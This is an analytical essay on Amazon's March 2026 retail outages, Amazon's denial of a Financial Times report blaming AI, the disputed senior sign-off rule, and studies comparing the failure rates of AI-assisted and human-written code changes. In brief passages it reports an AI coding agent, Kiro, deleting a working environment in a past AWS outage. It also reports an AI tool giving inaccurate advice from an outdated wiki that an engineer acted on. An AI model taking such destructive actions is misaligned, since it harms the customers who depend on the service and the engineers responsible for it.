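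## What was corrected, and what did Amazon's statement say?

Amazon replied on Wednesday 11 March, the day after the meeting, with a post on its corporate news site entitled "Correcting the Financial Times report about recent Amazon.com service incidents and AI". Quinn gives that date. A distributed copy of the text bears the time 00:37 UTC on 12 March, which was still 5:37 p.m. on the 11th in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

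Some reporters seem to have had the main denials a few hours earlier. Rogelberg's Fortune article, timestamped 3:49 p.m. Eastern on 11 March, already gives Amazon's position on AI-written code, AWS and senior approval, unless Fortune added those lines later. Before the meeting, Amazon had sent outlets such as Tom's Hardware only a general comment about reviewing the availability of its website and app. The first stories therefore went out without a denial, and several still lack one.

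Amazon said in the post that only one incident involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, the outages were unrelated, AWS played no part, and engineers who use AI tools face no new approval requirement.

### One incident with an AI tool, none with AI-written code

Amazon wrote that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools "in any way". It probably meant that AI tools did not contribute to the other failures, which is much easier to investigate than the literal claim. Taken literally, the "in any way" wording also excludes harmless uses, such as an engineer asking an assistant to explain some old code or draft a test. Amazon was pressing its developers to use AI coding tools, so this could easily have happened in one of the other incidents. To rule it out, Amazon would have had to check how its engineers prepared every change that went wrong.

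Amazon also wrote that the cause of the one exception was "unrelated to AI". Two paragraphs later, it traced the same incident to an engineer who had followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice. The two statements are compatible only if "cause" has an unusually narrow meaning. Amazon said the cause was that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". That explains why the error spread, but not why the engineer made it, which the bad advice partly explains. Under AWS's own guidance on reviewing incidents, the advice is a contributing factor.

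Quinn thought the admission did little to help Amazon, because it conceded that one person acting on bad information could break a live system. He also objected to Amazon publishing the post at all. AWS usually responds to an outage with a terse notice on its status page and sometimes a technical summary, and he could not recall it ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. Amazon had published two such posts in three weeks, both about AI. He concluded that the company was working harder to defend the reputation of AI than that of its engineers.

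Part of the contrast has a more innocent explanation. Newspapers seldom attribute an ordinary outage to a disputed cause, so Amazon seldom has anything to correct. Quinn's complaint was about how the company reacted, and it would stand even if every factual claim in the post were true. He did not think AI coding tools were uniquely dangerous or that Amazon's outages were unusually frequent or severe.

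The denial about AI-written code is more precise than the claim about AI tools, but it depends on a definition of "AI-written" that Amazon did not give. If an engineer accepts twenty lines from an assistant, rewrites five and adds thirty more, a company could count the result as AI-written, human-written or mixed. Such cases are common where engineers use AI tools daily. According to Tech Brew, the chief executives of Microsoft and Google have both said that AI writes around 30 percent of their companies' new code. Amazon's denial is strong if it meant that no AI tool had produced any line of the faulty changes, but it leaves out much of what engineers do with these tools if it meant only that no AI tool had written a whole change by itself.

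No outlet has produced a counterexample to Amazon's denial under either definition. Many headlines imply that AI-written code broke the retail site in March, but none of the coverage identifies the code. Amazon hasn't published the changes or its reviews of them, so the denial rests on the company's word.

### Separate outages, and no AWS involvement

The third assertion in Amazon's post, that the outages were "separate, unrelated operational issues", means that no single fault caused several of them. The available information about the outages of 2 and 5 March is consistent with this. The assertion covers only the outages the team reviewed at the meeting, not the preceding months.

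The denial about AWS is the best supported of the five. Amazon had already said on 5 March that AWS was working normally, and none of the reports names an AWS service whose failure caused a retail outage. The denial means that the faults were on the retail side, not that the affected systems had no connection to AWS, since the retail site uses it.

Amazon attributed the contrary claim to "some reports" without naming them, but examples are easy to find. Tech Brew opened with a string of outages at Amazon's "website and cloud services", and TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* attributed recent incidents at "Amazon and AWS" to faulty code. These descriptions are imprecise, though not plainly false, since an AWS service did fail in December 2025 and Amazon has never denied it. But a reader could easily conclude from them that AWS had failed again in March.

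The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry on the episode, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), attributes "multiple severe outages" in both the online store and AWS to AI-assisted code changes and inadequate review of AI-generated code. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the database as its official view. Even so, a researcher who counts AI incidents from such a database could record as fact two claims that Amazon denies.

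### "An agent" or "an AI tool"

Amazon's statement has two versions. In the distributed text, the engineer followed inaccurate advice that "an agent" had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In the later text on Amazon's site, the advice came from "an AI tool". Amazon has not publicly explained the change.

The change probably came after the afternoon of 12 March. Roytburg's article, published at 2:14 p.m. Eastern that day, quoted the "agent" version and attributed it to the blog post. Retail Gazette attributed the same words to a spokesperson. On 18 March, Quinn wrote that the advice had come from "an AI tool". He may have been following the revised text, but he was paraphrasing and could have chosen the phrase himself.

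The later wording is less specific, because "AI tool" also covers a simple assistant that only answers questions, so both versions can be accurate. In both, the software gave advice and a person acted on it. Neither implies that an agent changed a live system without a person's involvement, as Kiro reportedly did in December.

The difference matters mainly to readers checking the coverage against Amazon's site. Roytburg's headline and Retail Gazette's article both refer to an AI agent, as Amazon did earlier. The wording on Amazon's page is now only "an AI tool," so these readers might wrongly suspect the journalists of embellishing.

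### What did the Financial Times correct?

Amazon wrote that other media kept repeating false claims after the Financial Times "corrected some of its initial assertions", but Amazon didn't identify those assertions. Rogelberg, Roytburg, Retail Gazette and Quinn all covered Amazon's response, and none of them describes a correction.

Judging by the wording of Amazon's post, the most likely subject of a correction is the Financial Times's description of AI's role. The sentence about corrections directly follows the complaint that the newspaper had blamed AI-written code for several outages, and "those false claims" refers back to that complaint. The claims about AWS and approval requirements come later, and Amazon attributes them to "some reports" without naming the Financial Times. This evidence is slight, because a press office could arrange its paragraphs this way for other reasons.

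The corrections could also have been minor. Rogelberg and PC Gamer, both retelling the Financial Times, place Treadwell in "eCommerce Services", while Roytburg and Retail Gazette place him in "eCommerce Foundation". Correcting his job title would make Amazon's sentence true without affecting the dispute over AI. There is no evidence that the newspaper made this correction, but the example shows why corrections alone don't vindicate Amazon. The word "some" also implies that the newspaper left other disputed assertions unchanged.

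### Did Amazon require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes?

The most concrete disagreement is about a rule that would require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. According to Rogelberg's summary of the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote in his email that the meeting was partly to introduce extra guardrails on engineers' use of AI, including this rule.

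Such a rule would have changed how Amazon reviews code. *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, published on 10 March by the AI news site The Decoder, pointed out that Amazon had always reviewed code but that a separate approval requirement for AI output was new. Under the ordinary process as Liguori described it, a teammate reviews a change and doesn't need to be senior. The reported rule would have made the reviewer's required rank depend on the author's rank and on whether the author had used AI.

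Amazon's denials became more definite over two days. Tech Brew reported that a spokesperson disputed the new review process, but it quoted the general comment about "normal business", which doesn't mention approvals. Rogelberg reported that Amazon specifically denied requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. In its post, Amazon denied introducing "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools" and called reports to the contrary false.

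The last two denials differ slightly in scope. The one that Rogelberg reported covers only senior approval, but it applies to both existing and new rules. The one in the post covers any kind of approval, but only new requirements. Together they are hard to reconcile with the rule that the Financial Times described, but they are consistent with stricter approvals for every change, whether or not the engineer used AI. The peer review that Amazon made mandatory after the Cost Explorer incident was such a rule.

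All the articles about the sign-off rule depend on the Financial Times, so the evidence for it is weaker than their number suggests. They quote Treadwell's sentence about the site's poor availability word for word, but only paraphrase what he wrote about sign-off. None quotes an engineer who worked under the rule. Without his exact words on sign-off, readers can't tell whether Treadwell was announcing a decision, describing a plan or suggesting something for the teams to discuss.

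The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if senior sign-off was only a plan. Treadwell sent the email before the meeting and promised "short immediate term initiatives", so he could have proposed the sign-off and then dropped or changed it. The newspaper would then have reported the email correctly, and Amazon could truthfully say a day later that no such requirement existed. Rogelberg's wording is consistent with this, because she wrote that the meeting "would" be used to bring in the guardrails. Other outlets described the requirement as already in force. Tom's Hardware wrote that senior engineers "must now" approve AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder wrote that less senior staff "now require" sign-off.

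Someone may also have turned a general rule into a rule about AI. This happened at least once in the coverage of Amazon's safeguards. The peer-review rule applied to production access of any kind, but Quinn described it as covering "AI-generated production changes". Something similar may have happened to Treadwell's "controlled friction". Roytburg, citing CNBC, applied the phrase to deployments in the most critical parts of the shop, while Retail Gazette applied it to AI-assisted changes in those parts. If Treadwell's email called for senior approval of risky changes in general and mentioned AI as one example, a summary could easily have made AI the main point.

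The Financial Times may also have been right, and Amazon's denial may depend on a technicality, for instance if managers strongly encouraged senior review without formally requiring it. Roytburg leaned towards a version of this, writing that whatever Amazon called it, the message to engineers was more scrutiny of AI-assisted changes. That may fairly describe the mood inside the company, but it doesn't mean that senior review was required. Based on the public evidence, Treadwell probably raised the idea of senior sign-off in some form, but nothing shows that it ever took effect as a rule for AI-assisted changes.

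### Headlines that still carry the claim

The copy of The Decoder's article at its permanent address still has the headline that Amazon "makes senior engineers the human filter" and still presents the rule as fact. TechRadar's headline is further from the original report. It says Amazon is making "even senior engineers" get their code signed off, but in the Financial Times's report senior engineers gave the approval. TechRadar's text correctly describes the rule as approval by senior engineers but doesn't include Amazon's denial.

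The PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware headlines refer to the rule less directly, as "more human oversight over AI code" and "changes for code approval". Both articles state the rule without Amazon's denial. *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*, from the German technology news site heise, leads with the disputed cause instead and reports a requirement for review by experienced staff as a first result of the meeting. Roytburg's headline, with humans "further back in the loop", also suggests tighter human control, but her article includes the denial.

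These headlines partly support Amazon's complaint that false claims kept circulating. But The Decoder published before Amazon had specifically denied the rule, so its original mistake was treating a single newspaper's report as confirmed. Leaving the article unchanged after the denial is harder to excuse. Harvey had less excuse from the start, because eWeek's 12 March article listed senior sign-off as a known fact after Amazon had called that claim false.

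Some of the commentary also depends on the sign-off rule. The Decoder argued that experienced developers were moving from building software to checking what machines had built. PC Gamer argued that Amazon was adding to the work of a much smaller staff, and quoted a longstanding employee who found the daily workload "untenable". That employee's complaint doesn't depend on the rule. According to heise, developers had told the Financial Times that critical problems increased after the job cuts, and Amazon denied any connection. Amazon's public correction covers AI, AWS and approvals, but not the employee's complaint or the dispute over job cuts.

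## Can the briefing note and Amazon's statement both be true?

The briefing note and Amazon's statement can mostly both be true, because they cover different periods, use different categories and make different claims about causes. However, Amazon's claim that the cause of its one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with the note and with the rest of Amazon's statement.

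### Period, category and cause

The trend in the note reportedly began in the third quarter of 2025, so it lasted between five and eight months. Amazon's statement covers outages "over the course of a week". Suppose the retail teams had ten serious incidents in the longer period, AI tools played a part in four, and only one of those four fell in the final week. It could then be true both that "Gen-AI assisted changes" were a factor in the trend, as a manager might write, and that only one recent incident involved AI tools, as Amazon might say.

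Nobody outside Amazon knows whether the earlier incidents looked like this. Amazon said the second AI-related disruption that the Financial Times reported in February took place outside AWS, and Gizmodo reported that it had not affected any customer-facing AWS service. If it happened in the retail business, the note's author had at least one earlier case to count.

Amazon's denial about code can be explained by the difference between using an AI tool and deploying AI-written code, since the wiki incident involved only the former. But Amazon also said that only one incident involved AI tools "in any way", which is at least as broad as the note's phrase. If the note's author meant the same week, the plural "changes" fits badly with a count of one. The conflict disappears only if the author meant the longer period or used the plural loosely.

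The causal claims in the two documents also differ in strength. A root cause is an underlying condition that would let an incident recur if left unfixed, while a contributing factor only needs to have helped cause the incident. A manager could therefore call new uses of AI a contributing factor while agreeing with Amazon that the root cause was a missing safeguard.

| Briefing note, as reported | Amazon's statement | Do they conflict? |
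|---|---|---|
| A trend since the third quarter of 2025 | A few outages within a week | No, the periods differ |
| "Gen-AI assisted changes" were a factor | No incident involved AI-written code | No, AI can assist without writing code |
| "Changes" is plural | One incident involved AI tools | Only if both mean the same week |
| The incidents formed a "trend" | The outages were unrelated | No, separate faults can share a weakness |
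| The incidents had a "high blast radius" | One error had too broad an impact | No, they agree |
| New uses of AI without full safeguards contributed | The cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" | Yes, if the note covers that incident |

### Was the cause "unrelated to AI"?

Amazon has a reasonable argument for this claim. Outdated documents mislead people as well as software, and at least one team at Amazon treats such failures partly as documentation problems. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's servers. When an engineer corrects the agent, the agent also repairs the document that misled it. By that reasoning, the fault in March was in the wiki before the engineer consulted an AI tool.

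The argument also rests on containment, which means limiting how far a change can spread. Engineers will sometimes make mistakes whatever source they consult, so a large retailer needs systems in which one mistake does little harm. If Amazon only banned AI tools, the next engineer to mistype a number could cause an equally large outage. Better containment would keep such incidents small, including those caused by bad AI advice, even if engineers kept using the tools. It protects against many more kinds of error than a ban does, which is a good reason to give weak containment the most attention.

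Amazon had gone further in February, when it called the AI tool's involvement in the Cost Explorer failure a "coincidence", according to Engadget. That word doesn't fit the wiki incident, because Amazon says the engineer followed the tool's advice. Without that advice, the engineer might not have made the change.

Somarouthu's example also supports this objection, because the team's precautions make sense only if an agent can add to the harm that a bad document does. Besides repairing the document, the team stores each correction and supplies it to the agent in every later session. Each claim the agent posts links to the query behind it, so an engineer can check the evidence. About 97 percent of the agent's actions only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest.

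### The counterfactual test

One way to decide whether a factor contributed to an incident is to ask whether the incident would have happened without it. If not, the factor was necessary. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test.

In one version of the earlier Chicago warehouse example, the wrong cut-off time reaches every warehouse in the country. If the page had been current, the assistant would have given the right time. Without the assistant, the engineer might have asked a colleague who knew that the system had changed. Testing the setting first would have revealed the error. If the system had applied the new setting to only one warehouse, few shoppers would have seen a wrong date.

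The page, the advice, the engineer's decision and the missing limit were each necessary for the large outage, so proving that one was necessary doesn't rule out the others. An investigator also can't divide the outage into shares that add up to 100 percent, because removing any one factor would have prevented all of it. Amazon overlooked this when it wrote that the cause was unrelated to AI and that "instead" its systems had let an error spread, since bad advice and weak containment can both be causes of the same outage.

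Amazon's review method allows for several causes. In its guide to Correction of Error, AWS tells teams to plan a repair for every answer in the series of "whys", not only the last. The guide's worked example about a typing error ends with five things to fix. DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference talk by two AWS engineers, describes the questions as a tree instead of a chain, so one "why" can have several answers. A team could put the tool's advice on one branch and the missing limit on another.

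The test has a weakness because its result depends on what would have replaced the missing factor. If the engineer would otherwise have opened the same wiki page and made the same mistake, the AI tool wasn't a necessary cause. But if the tool filled a gap in the page, as Amazon's word "inferred" allows, a person reading the page might have reached a different conclusion.

The test also counts too many things as causes. Without a website, Amazon would have had no outage, but nobody would list the website as a cause. Investigators usually focus on conditions that were unusual or that someone could change. The AI advice probably meets both criteria, since the note's author described some uses of generative AI as "novel" and Amazon could change its guidance on them.

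Novelty alone doesn't make the advice the main cause, though. Surfing Complexity suggested comparing how often a way of working leads to an incident with how often it doesn't. Amazon's engineers presumably get imperfect answers from AI tools every day without breaking the shopping site, so bad advice isn't enough to cause an outage. The limit had presumably also been missing on many days when nothing went wrong, so the comparison counts against calling either one *the* cause.

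The word "unrelated" would be accurate only if the engineer would have made the same error without the tool, and Amazon did not claim that in its statement. Amazon could have defended a weaker claim, such as "AI was not the main cause".

### Does Amazon blame people to protect its tools?

Quinn argued that the wording reflects a pattern in which Amazon credits AI when AI-assisted work succeeds and blames a person when it fails. He called AI "Schrödinger's engineer", after the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead, because Amazon presents AI as the future of software development and also as uninvolved in any incident.

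Quinn's explanation is commercial. Amazon's chief executive had told staff that AI would help AWS reach $600 billion in annual revenue by 2036, up from $128.7 billion in 2025. Quinn accused the company of cutting staff, requiring the use of AI, and then blaming the remaining employees for supervising it badly.

Good evidence supports his account of the pressure. Roytburg reported that Andy Jassy, the chief executive, had told staff in a June memo that "efficiency gains" from AI would let Amazon employ fewer people. Jassy later attributed the October 2025 job cuts to culture, but another company memo about the same cuts cited "transformative technology".

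In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) published a memo to the company's software engineers. The memo urged anyone not yet using AI in their daily work to start as soon as possible. It also acknowledged that Amazon had in some cases measured the adoption of AI tools, or the number of tokens (small units of text) that engineers processed with them. It called such measures "deeply flawed" because they were disconnected from results, but added that they had so far correlated well with results. "Mandating" may be too strong a word, but Quinn was right that Amazon did more than suggest that engineers use AI.

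The best reply to Quinn begins with the full sentence in Amazon's statement, where Amazon called the mistake "user error" but also blamed its own systems for letting it spread. That is roughly what Amazon's review method requires of a team that finds human error. Amazon also said it had updated its internal guidance, so it didn't simply tell engineers to be more careful.

A defender of Amazon could add that software can't be held responsible for anything. People decided to give engineers the tool, let it draw on an old wiki and allowed one change to reach so many customers. Blaming the AI would give all of them a convenient excuse.

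This is a good argument against blaming AI, but it doesn't justify the label "user error". The user in this case was the engineer at the end of the process, who may have had no control over the wiki, the tool or the limits on changes. If human decisions caused the outage, managers and the people who designed those systems probably made many of the important ones. Terkowitz's memo says Amazon should judge engineers by long-term outcomes. A company could reasonably extend that rule to hold them responsible for mistakes they make with any tool. But a rule for judging employees is a poor explanation of an outage, because it can leave out what the tool did.

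Quinn wrote that a company with a healthy engineering culture would accept that the tool had contributed and explain what it was changing. Amazon briefly explained its changes but would not call the tool's advice part of the cause, so his criticism of the wording is justified. His account of the motive is plausible but harder to prove, because the posts show only how Amazon answered a newspaper. Nothing public shows that Amazon punished the engineer, and its internal review may have treated the engineer more generously than its press office did.

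### What can the deleted line show?

The deleted reference to AI might seem to settle the question of motive, but there are at least three possible reasons for the cut.

Someone may have removed the line to correct a mistake, after finding that AI tools played a part in only one incident. But Amazon still accepted that one incident involved an AI tool, so a strict correction would probably have changed the line to "one AI-assisted change", unless another part of the document already described that incident.

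Someone may instead have wanted softer language, and Amazon's reaction to the February story gives this some support. That person could have deleted the line even if it was entirely true, or replaced it with a vaguer phrase such as "new development tools". No outlet has published the final wording.

A manager might also have made the cut for reasons unrelated to accuracy or reputation, such as shortening the agenda, moving the subject to another meeting or dropping a point that the teams weren't ready to discuss.

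The timing of the deletion would help to show which explanation is right. A deletion soon after reporters contacted Amazon would suggest concern about publicity, while one made days before that, with a comment such as "only one of these used AI", would suggest a correction. Without the editing history, softening seems slightly more likely than a pure correction, because the reference disappeared completely. That is weak evidence, and it barely helps to establish whether the original line was true, since people delete embarrassing statements as well as false ones.

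If the deletion left no reference to AI in the final version, the conflict over "unrelated to AI" is between Amazon's statement and a draft that Amazon may never have adopted as its own view.

### How the OECD and Wharton classified the outages

The OECD's incident database classified the March outages as an "AI incident". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines this as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. Because the definition includes indirect causes, the wiki incident could meet that part of it even though a person made the change and no AI-written code was involved.

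Whether it caused a kind of harm that counts is less clear. techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024), a summary by a British technology trade association, lists examples such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, human rights violations, and damage to property or the environment. An abandoned shopping cart isn't property damage in the ordinary sense, and few people would call a shopping site critical infrastructure. However, the database's AI-generated explanation counts the disruption as "harm to communities and property (economic harm)", so the label is debatable but not absurd.

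The OECD entry's reasons for the label are much weaker. Besides attributing the outages to AI-generated code and including AWS, the entry describes them as "directly linked" to AI systems and refers to an AI "malfunction". The public evidence directly links an AI tool to only one incident, and in that case the tool may have accurately repeated an outdated page. The entry also cites service disruptions that affected millions of users. No published evidence shows that AI contributed to the 5 March outage, which caused almost all of that disruption if the internal figures are right.

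The entry doesn't mention Amazon's denials. The database's earlier entry on Kiro, OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), does record that Amazon blamed user error. It also calls the tool's actions "central" to the events, which is fair if Kiro did choose to delete a working environment. But it says Kiro made "unauthorized" changes, although engineers had reportedly let it make them and its permissions allowed it to. It also attributes at least two outages to AWS without mentioning that Amazon denied the second one had affected AWS.

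The Wharton article, by Jon Iwry of the school's Accountable AI Lab, is more careful about the incident. Iwry reported that only one incident involved AI tools and that the tool had given bad advice, not written bad code. However, he wrote that Amazon had called the engineer's reliance on that advice the "root cause", when Amazon had named its systems' failure to contain the error as the cause. Iwry's version is arguably a better explanation of how the incident began.

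He also stated as fact that Amazon had introduced additional senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes, although the company had denied this. He compared the "wiki hallucination" to the low scores of AI models on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests them on software engineering tasks in real codebases. A model could do well on that test and still give bad advice from an outdated wiki, because the test doesn't measure whether it can recognise that a company's internal instructions are out of date.

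Iwry concluded that what happened to Amazon "came from relying on a powerful but immature technology without proper safeguards". The part about safeguards is close to the briefing note and fits the wiki incident well. But his article opens with several outages, including the six-hour failure, and his conclusion blames immature AI for all of them. A faulty deployment that bypassed formal approval, as the 5 March change reportedly did, could have brought down the site without any AI tool.

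## Do AI-assisted changes cause more outages than other changes?

Amazon says it has "not seen compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools. A spokesperson made the statement to The Register, a technology news site, in February 2026, after the Cost Explorer failure. The sentence containing it began with incidents involving misconfigured access controls. In March, The Register asked whether Amazon still held this view in light of the briefing note. Amazon replied that the statement stood but provided no data for outsiders to check, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, which excerpts The Register's article.

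A company that had never compared the two kinds of change could truthfully make the same remark. A lack of evidence is informative only if someone has looked for a difference with enough data to find one. Amazon is best placed to do this because it can examine its own changes and incident reviews, but it hasn't said whether it has done so.

### What would count as evidence?

Comparing AI-assisted changes with other changes requires the failure rate of each, which is the share of changes that caused an incident. The number of outages involving AI tools isn't enough on its own, because it also depends on how often engineers use the tools. The failure rate for AI-assisted changes divided by the rate for other changes is the relative risk. A relative risk of 1 means that the two are equally risky, and 2 means that AI-assisted changes fail twice as often.

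Suppose a retailer makes 10,000 changes in a month, 2,500 of them with AI, and four changes cause incidents, one of them AI-assisted. The AI-assisted changes fail at a rate of 1 in 2,500 and the rest fail at the same rate (3 in 7,500), so the relative risk is 1. If engineers had used AI for only 1,000 of the changes and the incidents were the same, the rates would be 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000, and the relative risk would be 3.

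The total number of changes cancels out, so two shares are enough. If *f* is the share of incidents that involve AI and *s* is the share of changes that involve AI, then:

relative risk = [*f* / (1 − *f*)] / [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

Amazon said that one incident in the March outages involved an AI tool, and the Financial Times counted four incidents, so *f* would be one quarter. The answer also depends heavily on *s*, but there is no public figure for it for Amazon's retail business.

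| Share of changes involving AI | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.06 to 37 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.02 to 12 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 0.006 to 4 |

The same four incidents could therefore mean that AI tripled the risk of a change or cut it by two thirds. The intervals in the last column are wide because there are only four incidents. When one of four incidents involves AI, the 95 percent interval for the long-run share is roughly 1 to 81 percent. Even that range assumes the four are independent and typical of Amazon's incidents, which they may not be.

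The four incidents may also not be the ones Amazon reviewed. Amazon referred only to "a few" outages within a week. The relative risk at *s* = 25 percent would be 1.5 if there were three outages and 0.6 if there were six.

Google's figures give a rough idea of how large *s* might be. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of Google's changes in the programming language C++ that were mostly AI-written rose from 28 percent in April 2025 to 60 percent in March 2026. If *s* were 60 percent and AI-assisted changes accounted for one incident in four, their relative risk would be about 0.2, which would make them look much safer than other changes.

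But that calculation mixes two definitions. Google's figure covers code that AI wrote, while Amazon's one incident involved advice from an AI tool. An analyst who includes that incident in *f* must also include in *s* every change for which an engineer consulted an AI tool. The opposite mismatch would make AI look safer than it is. It would arise if Amazon counted only incidents in which a tool contributed to the mistake, but *s* covered every change in which a tool played any part.

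Google's figures also suggest that part of the "trend" in the briefing note may reflect growing use of AI tools. If AI-assisted changes are exactly as risky as others, their share of incidents will rise as fast as their share of changes. At Google, their share of incidents would have roughly doubled in a year.

A proper test needs many more incidents. Suppose half of all changes involve AI and AI doubles the risk, so AI-assisted changes cause two thirds of incidents. An analyst would need about 70 incidents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Few companies have 70 severe outages to study, but a large company could include smaller incidents, which are more common.

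### Comparing changes of similar risk

Even a large sample can mislead if engineers use AI for different kinds of changes than the ones they write themselves. In the invented example below, a retailer makes 20,000 changes, half of them with AI. Its engineers mostly use AI for routine changes to page text and write most changes to the checkout system themselves.

| Kind of change | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
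|---|---|---|
| Page text | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Checkout | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) |
| All changes | 58 of 10,000 (0.6%) | 181 of 10,000 (1.8%) |

AI doubles the risk of both easy and hard changes, but AI-assisted changes fail only a third as often as other changes overall, because most of them are easy. The comparison could instead overstate AI's risk at a company where engineers use AI for their hardest problems.

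A system that Meta uses to approve low-risk changes without waiting for a human reviewer shows the size of this effect. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reported that changes reviewed by this system caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. The system is designed to approve only changes that a risk model and several other checks rate as safe, so most of the dangerous ones went to people. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that the automated reviewer was 50 times better than a person.

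Meta's risk model could also make the comparison fairer. It scores every change by how likely it is to cause an incident. In one example from the paper, the riskiest 10 percent of changes include 60 percent of those that cause incidents, so a change in that group is more than 13 times as likely to cause one as a change outside it. A company with such scores could compare AI-assisted changes with other changes of similar risk. Otherwise, a modest difference in what engineers use AI for could hide a doubling of the failure rate or make it look as if one had occurred.

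### What have studies found?

The best evidence on individual changes comes from Google, where Tran and colleagues tracked 3.52 million changes over the year to April 2026 and examined the C++ ones in detail. As engineers work, Google's tools record which parts of a change AI produced, so the researchers didn't have to infer this from the finished code. AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, but engineers reverted them about 0.9 times as often. A build failure stops a change before it reaches customers, while a revert undoes a change that engineers have already accepted, so the extra mistakes in AI-written changes seem to have surfaced mainly before deployment.

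AI-written changes took more work to review, drawing 1.9 times as many comment threads that the author had to resolve before submitting the code as other changes did. The low revert rate therefore applies to AI-written code that has passed a demanding review. It may not hold where engineers skip review, as they reportedly did for the change that caused the 5 March outage.

The Google study is also observational, so engineers may have given AI easier tasks, and it covers only one company. It classifies changes by who wrote the code, so it would count a change like the one in Amazon's wiki incident as human-written if the engineer typed it. Reverts are also a poor measure of outages. At Meta, automatically reviewed changes had one third of the revert rate of other changes but one fiftieth of the incident rate.

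A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025, as part of an AI productivity drive, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes had fallen slightly.

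He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the level of April 2026 was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth even as the total rose. Customers notice the total number of outages, which can rise after a company adopts AI even if each change has become safer. The researchers caution that counting reverts misses many defects and incidents, and that developers chose when to start using AI.

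Studies of open-source software are also fairly favourable to AI. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, or edits that could stop other code from working, in 3.45 percent of 23,333 patches by AI agents and 7.40 percent of 36,991 patches by people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that revert rates varied by agent, and that commits (saved sets of edits) by one agent, OpenHands, were reverted 34 percent more often than human commits. These comparisons don't measure failures in a running service, and few open-source projects resemble Amazon's shop.

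Evidence about whole teams and companies, by contrast, links AI adoption to less stable software delivery. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about how quickly their teams deliver changes and how often those changes fail. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) reports that in DORA's 2024 survey, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2 percent decline in delivery stability. The 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 responses, according to *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025). It linked AI to faster delivery but again to lower stability.

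The surveys rely on what people report about their own teams at one point in time. A team under pressure to ship might both adopt more AI and break more things, without one causing the other. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the 2025 results were expressed in standard deviations, which makes them hard to translate into outages.

Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives the most alarming figure. Using data from 2026, it lists a 242.7 percent increase in incidents per pull request, to about 3.4 times as many, among the effects of AI. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in persuading managers that they need better measurements, and an increase this large needs independent confirmation. But Faros did count incidents, which the Google study and the study of the productivity drive did not.

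These results may conflict less than they seem to. If AI produces so much code that reviewers can't keep up, human-written changes will get worse reviews too. Both kinds of change will then fail more often, and comparing them within the company will show no difference. A comparison between companies, or of one company before and after it adopted AI, can detect this harm but can't easily separate it from the effects of other differences. A relative risk of 1 at Amazon would therefore not rule out that AI had made the site less reliable.

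Alenezi reviewed the published evidence and found only one quasi-experiment that measured all four of DORA's original metrics. The change failure rate fell from 14.3 to 8.7 percent, but the experiment covered just 42 changes by one team, so one or two more failures would have altered the result. Alenezi then simulated software teams and found that a study would need about 50 teams to detect the effect of AI on stability. AI-generated code raised failure rates in the simulation, but that result follows from the model's assumptions and isn't independent evidence that AI does so in practice.

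The research published so far doesn't contradict Amazon's remark, at least for individual changes that go through normal review. But it also doesn't show that AI tools are safe for a large shopping site, because the studies with the best data measured reverts and build failures, not outages.

### More code for the same reviewers

The first rival explanation is that AI tools let engineers write more code than their colleagues can check. On this view, the volume of changes leads to more outages, even if AI-written code is no worse than human-written code.

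Adams and colleagues reported that code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51 percent in a year and the typical human-submitted change roughly doubled in size, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. They attributed more than 80 percent of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, which led the company to review its quality and reliability controls, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

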